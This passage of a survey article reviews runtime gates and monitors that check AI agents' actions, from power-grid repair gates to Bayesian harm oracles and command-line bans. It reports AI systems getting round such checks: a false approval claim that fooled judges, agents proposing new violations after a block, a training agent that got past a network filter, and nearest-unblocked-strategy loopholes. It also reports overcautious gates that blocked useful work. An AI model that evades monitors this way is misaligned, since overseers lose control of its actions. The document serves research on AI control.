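MENTOR checks only tool calls, so it can't stop an agent from promising a customer a refund that the policy forbids. Anand and colleagues say that it doesn't suit tasks where the agent must talk with a person, as in the original τ²-bench. These results therefore cover only the database work of customer service.

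### Rules that no single call breaks

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that plan medical evacuations and supply convoys. In one example, an agent requests protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. The cargo field is still set to "cargo", and ammunition appears only in the accompanying note. Each call is acceptable alone, but together they send a marked medical aircraft carrying ammunition across the front line.

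Their gate uses three monitors, one for locations, one for the order of events and one for the meaning of text. Each monitor returns a verdict, which can be "unsure", and a program combines the three. The gate tries each call on a copy of the simulated world and carries it out only if the combined verdict permits it.

With all three monitors, no attack in the tests succeeded, but each monitor alone and every pair let a substantial share through. The gate blocked no legitimate action in the tests. Each check took microseconds, so programs like these need far less compute than a second language model that reads every call. In simulated missions, a planner that ignored the policies broke them in most runs without the gate and in none with it.

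Four in five runs in which the gate refused a call still reached a permitted outcome. This recovery rate is much higher than in Sah and colleagues' tests, but the planner, tasks and rules all differ. Kekatos and colleagues add that their assurance fails when the gate doesn't cover every tool or when an attacker can forge the evidence.

### When the gate blocks the repair

Gates that check tool calls are usually designed for systems that start in a permitted state. Suppose a customer's account already has two faults, a duplicate charge and an expired discount. If the gate allows a call only when the account would comply with every rule afterwards, the agent can't repair either fault. The gate will block the refund because the discount is still wrong, and block the discount's removal because the charge is still wrong.

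Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, tested this problem in a simulated power grid with overloaded lines. A language model, Qwen3-14B, proposed one action at a time, and the gate tried each proposal on a copy of the simulator. Their gate, SiLR, compares the state before and after the action. Let S be the set of overloaded lines and σᵢ the size of the overload on line i. In its ideal form, the gate allows an action if

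S(after) ⊆ S(before), and σᵢ(after) ≤ σᵢ(before) for every line i.

In other words, an action may leave lines overloaded, but it must not overload a new line or make an existing overload worse. They compared this gate with several others on 21 runs that each needed more than one action:

| Gate | Runs repaired |
|---|---|
| No gate | 1 |
| Allow only if no overload remains | 0 |
| Allow if the total overload does not rise beyond a small margin (best of four versions) | 9 |
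| Allow if no new line becomes overloaded | 20 |
| SiLR | 21 |

The total is a poor guide because it can fall while one fault gets worse. For example, if an action changes the overloads on two lines from 10 each to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1 even though one overload has nearly doubled. SiLR rejects that action, but both of the gates above it in the table would allow it.

The 21 runs came from only three starting situations. Across all 24 situations, with five runs each, the gate that used the total repaired 96 of 120 runs, the gate against new overloads repaired 113, and SiLR repaired all 120. The strict yes-or-no gate still repaired none, because every situation needs several steps.

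Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb rule already avoided this deadlock by forbidding only new violations. SiLR adds a limit on how much an existing violation can worsen, but in practice it allows each overload to grow by about 5 percent per step, so an overload could in theory grow by almost half over the eight steps of a run. SiLR also needs a simulator that reproduces the effect of each call exactly. A shop can test a refund on a copy of its database, but it has no exact model of how a customer will respond.

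### Seeing a violation several steps ahead

The gates above either check the next call or, like MENTOR's, look ahead using rules about the order of calls. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how likely an agent is to break a rule later. In the paper's example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the user asks it to fetch a package from the porch, it breaks no rule by leaving, but the risk that it will break one rises the longer it stays away.

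ProbGuard describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often recorded runs moved from one combination of facts to another. In one set of recordings, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 transitions that began in the kitchen with the stove off, so the estimated probability is about 17 percent. ProbGuard also gives a small probability to transitions that are possible but missing from the recordings.

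These estimates form a Markov chain, which resembles the drone's Markov decision process without the choice of actions. The probability of staying safe from state s is

p(s) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s) · p(s′),

with p = 0 for unsafe states and p = 1 for states from which the agent can no longer reach an unsafe one. Suppose that a robot with the stove on leaves the kitchen in 10 percent of cases and otherwise turns the stove off, and that a robot that leaves returns in time in 70 percent of cases. The probability of staying safe is 0.97 in the kitchen and 0.7 once the robot has left. With a threshold of 0.8, ProbGuard would intervene as soon as the robot left, before it had broken the rule.

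When ProbGuard responded by prompting the household agent again, unsafe behaviour fell by 65 percent, and the agent completed about 80 percent as many tasks as it did without monitoring. When it stopped the agent instead, unsafe behaviour fell by 94 percent, but the agent completed even fewer tasks. In simulated driving, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that raised no false alarms.

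Like Goodall and Belardinelli's shield, ProbGuard predicts what the agent will probably do, not whether it could still avoid the violation. The prediction depends on recordings of that agent's past behaviour, so a company that replaced its model would need new recordings. Someone also has to choose which facts to record. If a customer-service monitor recorded only whether the agent had looked up a customer, looking up the placeholder name "John Doe" would count the same as looking up a real customer.

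## Proposals to check a general AI's plans against a model of the world

SiLR could try out each repair because its simulator reproduced the power grid exactly. A general AI might propose a new drug, a trading strategy or a change to a city's water supply, and no simulator covers them all. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless proposes that a separate program approve everything such an AI produces before it takes effect.

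The gate has three parts:

- A world model predicts what would follow from the AI's output.
- A safety specification defines mathematically which results are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the output meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The drone's shield has all three parts, with a 36-cell grid as its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same arrangement for much harder cases, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The specification would reject any sequence that could help someone make a pathogen, and the world model would relate molecular structures to disease. The verifier would have to show that the risk from a particular sequence is below a cautious limit.

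They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, with checks against human-made ones | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
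| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics | Logical rules that use learned concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the rule must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
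| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues call a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches level 8. One system can mix levels, for example by using a stricter model of its own sensors than of the people around it.

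Even the strongest safety proof applies only to the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90 percent for 100 steps and 37 percent for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI for limited periods and monitoring whether the model's predictions come true. A backup system must be ready to take over, because switching off an AI without a replacement can be dangerous, for example when it is driving a car.

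### Cells, customers and the word "harm"

Andrew Dickson argues in his essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of rules. He expects that even with such rules, models and measurements of starting conditions would be too inaccurate to support strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one proposal would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

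Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this, acknowledging that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that only data can supply. But they reject the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. They also argue that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model makes explicit, and that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate models must be possible.

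The argument from dangerous AI is the weakest of these. An AI can succeed with one plan that it understands well, but the gate needs a model that covers every way a plan could do harm. The AI's model may also be a network that nobody can interpret. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate.

They suggest modelling people by listing everything a person might do instead of predicting what that person will do. The verifier must then show that the plan is safe in every case, as the drone's shield does for the wind. But people can do far more than the wind can. If the model allows for any customer being violent, the verifier will reject a plan to open a kitchen shop, because somebody could misuse a knife. For the verifier to approve the shop, the designers must exclude some behaviour or accept some risk, and both require estimating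 what people will do.

The specification is also hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people disagree about borderline cases of "harm", and that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. A designer could instead use something easier to measure, such as hospital admissions, but a measure that usually tracks harm can stop doing so once a capable planner optimises for it (Goodhart's law). For example, a planner could keep admissions low by making hospitals harder to reach.

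Their best reply is that a rule for a whole system is sometimes easier to write than a rule for its parts. It may be impossible to define formally when a car's vision system has recognised an object correctly, but engineers can define a collision. However, there is no comparable rule for medical advice or investments.

### The British programme turns to software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed these ideas with a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes one part of the original plan, a shared language and platform for world models, specifications and proofs. Another part would develop the machine learning to use them, and DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists an £18 million call for a single team to lead its second phase.

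ARIA stopped that selection shortly before applications closed. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple explained that he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without a dedicated team. The programme expanded its work on the platform instead. In 2026 ARIA announced a shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. Nora Ammann, another author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, now directs the programme. ARIA is giving £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the correctness of software and hardware in real use, including code on millions of Android devices.

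Critics object less to this work. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to develop verified software, but he doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety, and he thinks that building it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

Software is well suited to proof because its specification can be exact. Max Tegmark, also an author of the 2024 proposal, gives what he calls a toy example in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. A neural network learns to add, and an automated method extracts the network's algorithm as Python code. The researchers then prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones absent from the training data. The proof also needs no model of cells or customers.

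### Keeping several theories of the world

When nobody knows which model of the world is right, a gate can check an action against many. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the data and one of them right. If the most pessimistic member considers an action safe enough, so does the member who is right. In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so the gate can ignore those that the data has made very unlikely.

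Each theory i starts with a prior probability P(i). Bayes' rule updates this to a posterior probability P(i | Z) after observations Z, which favours theories that predicted Z well. The gate ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let K be the set of theories it keeps and i* the true one. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α < δ · P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every proposed action x,

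P(harm | x, Z, i*) ≤ max P(harm | x, Z, i), taken over all i in K.

The true risk is therefore no higher than the worst risk under any theory the gate has kept. The gate rejects an action if that worst risk is above a limit C.

Suppose an AI that runs a town's water supply proposes switching off the main pump for repairs. Under theory A the backup pump works, and the chance that the town loses its water is 1 percent. Under theory B the backup is faulty, and the chance is 60 percent. Each theory has a prior of 0.5. Engineers test the backup repeatedly, and a working pump always passes, while a faulty one passes half the time. If it passes every test, the calculation goes like this:

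| Tests passed | Posterior of theory B | Average risk | Worst risk, α = 0.04 | Worst risk, α = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30.5% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 4.5% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1% | 60% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1% | 1% |

With C at 5 percent, a gate that uses the average risk would approve the repair after four tests. With α = 0.04, the cautious gate needs five tests, and its guarantee holds with probability at least 92 percent (δ = 0.04/0.5 = 0.08). With α = 0.004, that lower bound rises to 99.2 percent, but the gate needs eight tests.

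The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list. If the backup pump works but draws from a contaminated tank, neither theory includes the danger, and the gate will approve the repair.

Different interpretations of "harm" can also be separate theories, which partly answers the objection that nobody can define it. In one theory, the harm signal might report actual harm, and in another, whatever somebody recorded as harm. While the records are accurate, the data can't distinguish the two theories, so a gate with a small enough α keeps both. If tampering with the records is also harmful under the first theory, the gate can block the first attempt.

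### A game that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested the gate in a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times. A hidden pattern of ten 0s and 1s determines each action's average reward, so there are 1,024 possible patterns, all equally likely at first. If a reward exceeds a certain limit, the game explodes and the agent dies, so the agent tends to prefer the most dangerous actions.

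Over 10,000 games, when α was close to 0, the gate rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the gate rejected very few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the gate did about as well as one that used the average risk.

If each pattern counts as one theory with a prior of 1/1,024, α must be below about 0.001 for the theorem to guarantee anything, and below 0.0001 for 90 percent confidence. At values that low, the gate blocks nearly everything, so the theorem helps least at the settings where the gate is most useful. With a large α, the gate usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion.

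Even a gate that knew the true pattern let the agent die often when C was 10 percent. An agent that takes a 10 percent risk 25 times dies in about 93 percent of games. The drone's probabilistic shield lets risk accumulate in the same way. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could show the agent harmless ways to act.

Exact calculations of this kind are usually too slow for large models, so the proposals would use neural networks trained to estimate the probabilities. The agent that proposes actions may learn to exploit errors in these estimates, which is another open problem. If the estimator had goals of its own, it might also approve actions that served them.

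*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would answer questions about the world without acting in it. To keep it from developing goals, its designers could use a training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world, or ask it only counterfactual questions, which are about hypothetical cases. Such a system could supply the risk estimates for a gate that blocks another AI's dangerous actions. It might be less likely to give misleading estimates on purpose, but its estimates could still be wrong.

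### A safety filter for language agents

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) brings control theory closer to a working gate for language models. Its filter, ReGuard, is a small language model with about a billion parameters that learns a safety value by the same kind of calculation as the robot arm's filter, but its state is a written description and its actions are words. A simulator supplies the safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a shopping budget.

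In the first test, each model steered a simulated car past obstacles, choosing at each step whether to turn left, turn right or go straight:

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that knows the car's exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The GPT models had no training on this task, so the comparison favours ReGuard. ReGuard was also less reliable at judging moves than at driving. It approved 99 percent of the moves it could recover from, but also 44 percent of those it couldn't.

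The researchers then used ReGuard to protect other language models as they drove, and compared it with a classifier that could only stop the car. The classifier prevented crashes by ending the run, so the cars reached their goals no more often than without it. Adding a recovery policy didn't help much, because the classifier predicted only whether the next move would cause a crash, and by the time it raised an alarm, it was often too late to avoid one.

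In a shopping test, the agent could remove up to five items to bring a cart under $50. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, while the model the researchers built ReGuard from succeeded with five. In another test, ReGuard gave written advice to a simulated driver, also a language model. The advice raised the share of safe trips from 44.9 to 64.2 percent, or from 26.4 to 41.6 percent if the driver listened only to urgent warnings. But the researchers had told ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so the test measured only how well it could persuade the driver.

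Pandya and colleagues note that training requires a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and that each filter enforces one fixed rule.

### Predicting the result of a click

Agents that use websites and office software rarely have such a simulator, so some researchers use a language model to predict what an action will do. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that upgrades a computer's main copy of Python to get a project running. The upgrade solves the immediate problem but breaks other software that needs the old version, and fixing the damage may require reinstalling the whole system.

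Before each action, SafePred uses a language model to predict the immediate effect on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, then checks both against written policies. If the risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and revises its plan. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, SafePred has roughly a level 1 world model and a level 2 specification, with no quantitative guarantee.

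On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which a GPT-4o agent followed the policies from 87 to 99 percent. The share of tasks it completed while following the policies rose from 22 to 34 percent. On WASP, which tests prompt injection, that share rose from 51.2 to 96.4 percent.

The evidence on delayed harm is much weaker. The OS-Harm percentages are consistent with 44 tasks with long-term risks and 56 others. The agent followed the policies in 41 of the 44 long-term tasks without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. With SafePred, it safely completed 34 percent of all 100 tasks, a figure that Chen and colleagues report as the result for the long-term tasks alone. Their results for the other 56 imply that it safely completed 11 of the 44, compared with 10 without a guardrail.

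SafePred also flagged 4.5 percent of safe actions as unsafe on WASP. If such errors were independent, a task of 20 safe steps would have about a 60 percent chance of at least one needless interruption.

Hu, Cristea and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Plausible Prediction*, tested whether predictions like these contain the facts needed for a safety decision. For example, a model may correctly predict that an agent will succeed in installing an update but omit the reason to refuse, which is that the source is unverified. People judged 86.1 percent of 3,000 predictions from ten open models to be plausible.

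The models also had to decide whether to carry out each action, ask the user or block it. One model, WebSynthesis-Qwen3-8B, approved only 0.08 percent of unsafe actions and blocked 99.9 percent of those it should have blocked. But it never asked the user when it should have. If it controlled a shopping agent, a purchase that needed the user's confirmation would probably never go through.

Hu and colleagues then trained models to include the relevant safety evidence in their predictions. The predicted evidence could improve substantially while the decisions got worse. Adjusting how a program converted the models' scores into decisions recovered much of the lost accuracy for some models, but they still did poorly when cases differed only in what the user had authorised.

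## Why a fixed list of actions makes the methods work, and what changes without one

AlphaZero's mask can be perfect because its chess network has 4,672 possible moves and the rules settle whether each one is legal. A general AI that may write any text or run any program has no such list. The ten kinds of system fall at or between these extremes:

| System | Actions | Source of the ban | Model | Guarantee if the model is right | Main failure | Forbidden option |
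|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File planner | Listed commands | User's rule about effects | Written preconditions and effects | No new damage | An effect missing from a description | Never enters the plan |
| Game players | Fixed list of moves | Rules of the game | The rules, or a learned model in MuZero | No illegal move in play | Illegal choices once the mask is gone | Never generated |
| Delivery drone | A few moves per cell | Safety rule | Grid with every wind outcome | No crash, or a limited risk | Wind or buildings missing from the grid | Never generated, or vetoed |
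| Aircraft | Continuous controls | Engineers' limits | Equations of flight | Stays within the limits | Wind, control lag, faulty instruments | Vetoed |
| Robot arm | Continuous movements | Labelled images of failures | Learned from camera images | No formal one | Unfamiliar objects | Vetoed |
| Household robot | Fixed list of skills | Choice of skills, plus written rules | Record of the room's state | No unlisted skill | Harm from a combination of skills | Never generated; monitors veto sequences |
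| Email assistant | Fixed tools, open arguments | Planner's program and source policies | Tags on each value | Injected text adds no calls | A wrong value in a permitted call | New calls never generated; bad arguments vetoed |
| Token masking | Fixed vocabulary, endless texts | Grammar or type rules | Parser | Finished text fits the grammar | Harm in valid form | Never generated |
| Customer-service agent | Tools with open arguments | Translated company policy | Formal rules and labelled facts | No call that breaks the formal rules | Mistranslation, unfinished tasks | Usually vetoed |
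| General AI (proposed) | Any output | Specification of harm | World model, or several theories | A limit on risk | Missing facts, vague "harm" | Vetoed |

Vetoes become more common as actions become harder to list, because a veto only has to test the one action the system proposes, while a mask has to describe every permitted action before the system chooses. But a veto has to catch the forbidden action every time, and the system may be able to try again after each refusal.

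### Four conditions for a reliable ban

The strongest guarantees in the table depend on four conditions: the test covers every action the system can take, it gives the right answer for each, a safe action is always available, and the model predicts consequences correctly.

A fixed list is the easiest way to cover every action, but equations can also do it. The jet's controls vary continuously, so its designers couldn't list every command. They could still describe the safe ones with equations that apply to the whole range. A household robot that writes its own programs has neither a list nor such equations.

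A test can cover every action and still be wrong. The robot's skills can each pass a test but cause a fire in combination, so the test has to account for what has already happened. The robot arm's learned classifier and the customer-service agent's translated manual can also be wrong.

The drone's shield keeps a safe action available by staying inside the winning region, and the jet's filter does it with a backup manoeuvre. Software gates usually have an easier option, which is to refuse the action, because an unsent email rarely harms anyone. But refusing is not always safe. In the power-grid tests, a gate that rejected every partial repair left the lines overloaded.

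A model of what each action changes is the hardest condition to meet outside a game. Weld and Etzioni require each action's description to list every fact the action changes, even facts that follow from others. If a planner moves block A from block B to block C, the description must include that A is no longer on B and that B is now clear. Writing such descriptions is tedious for blocks, and nobody could write them for every program on an office computer.

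These conditions apply to each rule separately, so an email assistant can meet all four for the rule "never call the delete tool" but not for "never reveal personal information". A filter can still be useful when a condition isn't met. The robot arm's filter prevented most of the spills even though its test and model were imperfect.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Some rules are out of reach even for a monitor with a perfect record of events. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule, as firewalls do. Such a monitor sees what the program has done so far. It doesn't know what the program will do next or what it would have done with different inputs. The monitor therefore works under three limits:

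- It must judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- It must reject a run as soon as the steps so far are unacceptable, even if a later step would put things right, because the program might stop before that step.
- It must reject every unacceptable run after a finite number of steps.

Schneider showed that any rule a monitor can enforce within these limits is a safety property. Access control is a safety property because a violation occurs the moment someone attempts a forbidden operation. A rule that nobody waits forever for a shared printer is a liveness property instead, but a ten-minute limit on waiting is a safety property.

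Rules against leaks fail for another reason. A client can infer from the email assistant's "Yes" that the notes mention layoffs, but only because the assistant would have sent "No" if they didn't. A monitor that observes a single run can't check what the assistant would have sent if the notes had been different.

It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example that a program may not send any message after it has read a file. An automaton with two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", is enough for this. The rule prevents the leak but also blocks every harmless message that follows a file read, so an email assistant could hardly do its job.

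Schneider's limits don't apply to software that analyses a whole program before it runs. CaMeLoT does this, so it can reject a program in which a payment might not lead to a confirmation.

### The exact limit for tool calls

Ray adapts this theory to gates on an assistant's tool calls, which carry data such as addresses and amounts and often can't be undone. He requires a gate to be sound and also transparent, meaning it never changes a run that would have obeyed the rule without it.

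He proves that, if at least one run can obey the rule, a gate can meet both requirements exactly when the rule is a safety property and a program can always determine whether the history so far obeys it. The gate adds the proposed call to the history and refuses the call if the extended history breaks the rule. To cap daily payments to each person, the gate needs a running total for every recipient, so a rule language without counters can't express the cap.

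Letting the gate substitute another action may preserve more useful work, but it doesn't let the gate enforce more rules. A mechanism that could hold back a payment until the assistant proposed the confirmation could enforce more rules, but Ray's gates have to decide on each call immediately.

Companies may also want to check the rules themselves, since a rule that can never block anything probably contains a mistake. Ray proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a rule could ever block anything if the rule language has two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero. These counters can imitate any computer program, so the check would have to determine whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, which is impossible in general. The gate can still enforce the rules one call at a time.

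The check becomes possible if the counters only go up and each test compares one total with a fixed limit, though it may be slow. This restricted language can still express spending caps, identity checks before access, and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission.

### When the judge can be wrong

These results assume that the gate always gets correct answers, but for some rules it has to rely on a language model's judgement. The model gives each call a risk score, and the gate blocks calls that score above a threshold. With a lower threshold, the gate misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless calls.

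Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to show that each miss rate has a minimum rate of false blocks for a given body of information. Combining judges that read the same information can't lower this minimum, but more information may. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls, in which one instruction came from the user and the other from untrusted tool output. A judge that saw only the call would have to guess. When given the context, a 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised call as riskier in about 97 percent of pairs, and a 3-billion-parameter model did so in 56 percent.

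Misses also add up over a long task. If a share q of proposed calls break the rule, the judge misses a share β of those, and the steps are independent, then the chance of at least one violation in H steps is

1 − (1 − qβ)^H.

With q = 0.1, β = 0.05 and 20 steps, this is about 9.5 percent.

Ray then had 23 judges score 132 instructions, 35 of them harmful, and set each threshold from labelled examples so that the miss rate would stay below a target. With a target of 5 percent, every judge had to block everything, mainly because there was too little data. Each half of the data held only 17 or 18 harmful examples, and the standard version of the method needs at least 19 to certify 5 percent, even if the judge catches them all. With a target of 10 percent, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1 percent of harmful instructions and blocked 78 percent of harmless ones. The judges saw only short instructions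 without context, so they might do better in a real assistant.

An attacker can raise a judge's miss rate. When Ray added a short false claim of approval to the text, the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

### How a block changes the next proposal

When a mask removes a chess move, the program picks another move in the same position. But when a gate refuses an assistant's call, the assistant may read the refusal and change its approach. In Ray's example, two agents have identical judges and behave identically without a gate. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Recordings made without a gate would be the same for both agents, so they can't be used to predict how well the gate will work.

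He also ran an assistant with and without gates on the same simulated tasks, 949 runs for each condition:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Lenient | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The strict gate prevented most attacks but greatly reduced useful work, an effect related to the verifier tax. In a separate comparison of 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes what the agent does, though some could also reflect ordinary variation between runs.

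Dantas and colleagues describe runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents, but say its existing guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

### Many commands with one effect

A command line, where a user or an assistant types commands that run programs, shows what happens when the list of actions is open. Suppose the rule is that an assistant must not destroy the files on a shared disk. A file can lose its contents through the delete command, through any program that writes files, or through a program that the assistant has just written. There are three ways to enforce the rule:

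| Method | What it checks | What it still allows | Useful work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban certain names | Whether the command is on a list of forbidden ones | Any other command with the same effect | Very little |
| Allow only listed names | Whether the command is on a list of approved ones | Harmful uses of approved commands | Anything the designer didn't anticipate |
| Make the disk read-only | Whether any program is trying to change the disk | Harm that doesn't involve changing the disk | Every change, including those the user wants |

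A list of forbidden names is sound only if it includes every command that can destroy a file. Nobody can complete such a list, because people and assistants keep writing new programs. If the designers miss a command, the assistant can use it and the gate won't block it. Testing the gate on the listed commands wouldn't reveal the missing ones.

With a list of approved names, the gate blocks a new command until someone adds it, so a mistake is more likely to stop useful work than to destroy a file. SayCan's list of skills works the same way. But approving a program name allows far more than approving a skill like "pick up the sponge", because the same program can do different things depending on its arguments. If an approved program can run other programs, the list barely restricts the assistant.

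The operating system refuses every attempt to change a read-only disk, whichever program makes it, so the protection doesn't depend on program names. The read-only setting turns destroying a file from a forbidden action into an invalid one. This works only if the operating system has no relevant fault and the assistant cannot change the setting.

This rule is blunter than Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraint, which allows deleting a file that is already on tape. The designer can let the assistant do some of the work the rule prevents by giving it copies of the files in a separate folder, where it can change anything. A person or a simple program then decides which changes to copy back. This still requires judgement, but about a finite set of changed files instead of every possible command.

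The read-only disk removes only one effect. It doesn't stop the assistant from emailing a file to a stranger or making a payment, so each of those needs its own barrier. Some effects have no obvious barrier. For example, no setting can let an assistant write to a customer but stop it from misleading them.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

A gap in a list of forbidden commands matters more if the system is searching for the best way to reach its goal. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the wiki Arbital. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give them heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it turns to cocaine. They then penalise a list of drugs, and it starts planning research into a new one.

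Suppose the AI's best plan under its goal U is X, and the programmers add a penalty P that covers X. The best plan under the new goal is then often a plan X′ that resembles X but falls just outside P. The AI may seem to behave well for a while because it hasn't yet found X′. The problem returns when the AI becomes more capable and has more options to consider.

The argument rests on three assumptions:

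- The AI chooses plans by their consequences, or by some other search in which the reason for choosing X also favours similar plans.
- The domain is so rich that nobody can list every plan that resembles X. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on the centre square is complete, because no other square works almost exactly like it.
- The programmers can't define exactly what they want. A chess program can search freely because the rules define a win.

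Searching for the nearest permitted option is harmless if the boundary of the forbidden region is in the right place. The car's safety filter does this by design, and this is safe because its barrier function accounts for the stopping distance. If the filter banned only one acceleration, the nearest alternative would be almost as dangerous.

Yudkowsky points out that people do the same when they obey the letter of a law but avoid its purpose. A comment on *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* quotes Douglas Lenat's account of an early software example, his program Eurisko, which designed fleets for a naval war game. The organisers changed the rules to stop one of its tactics, but the changes created more loopholes than they closed. Under the new rules, one design had a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses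 training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI reported that in September 2026 an agent in a training run got past a network filter, even though the reward signal already penalised such behaviour.

Yudkowsky concludes that AI systems should choose from cautious categories of plans that people have approved, rather than from everything people haven't banned. Like a list of approved commands, this approach excludes good plans that nobody anticipated.

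In the comments, a reader named Paul agrees that adding penalties to a badly defined goal would fail, but doubts that sensible designers would build such a system. Yudkowsky suspects that he and Paul disagree about whether advanced AI systems will choose the highest-scoring plan from a rich set of options. Yudkowsky expects that they will, even if their designers intend something else.

Another reply is that an AI could refuse some actions on principle, whatever they would achieve. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, finds this promising but acknowledges that it doesn't fully answer the argument. An AI that also cares about long-term results could look for a harmful plan that its principles permit. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, is more sceptical that moral rules of this kind would make an AI safe.

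Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, proposes that the AI should treat a ban as evidence about what people value. In his example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag, losing 1 point per turn and 100 points if it runs over a baby. With only those penalties, it avoids the baby and crushes some vases. Armstrong's robot instead learns from other examples that people value about one object in six, at a tenth of the value of a baby. For a nine-turn route over two unknown objects, it expects a score of

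−9 − 10 × (2/6) ≈ −12.3.

The robot can compare this with longer routes that crush fewer objects. If people keep finding that they valued more objects than they had said, the robot can raise its estimate above theirs and take more care.

Whether an AI would learn the broader rule depends partly on which rule is simpler. A commenter on the post about learning patches notes that "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases", so a learner that prefers simple rules would probably generalise correctly. But if people reward an AI by pressing a button, the same preference could lead it to conclude that only the button matters, since that may be the simplest explanation of its rewards.

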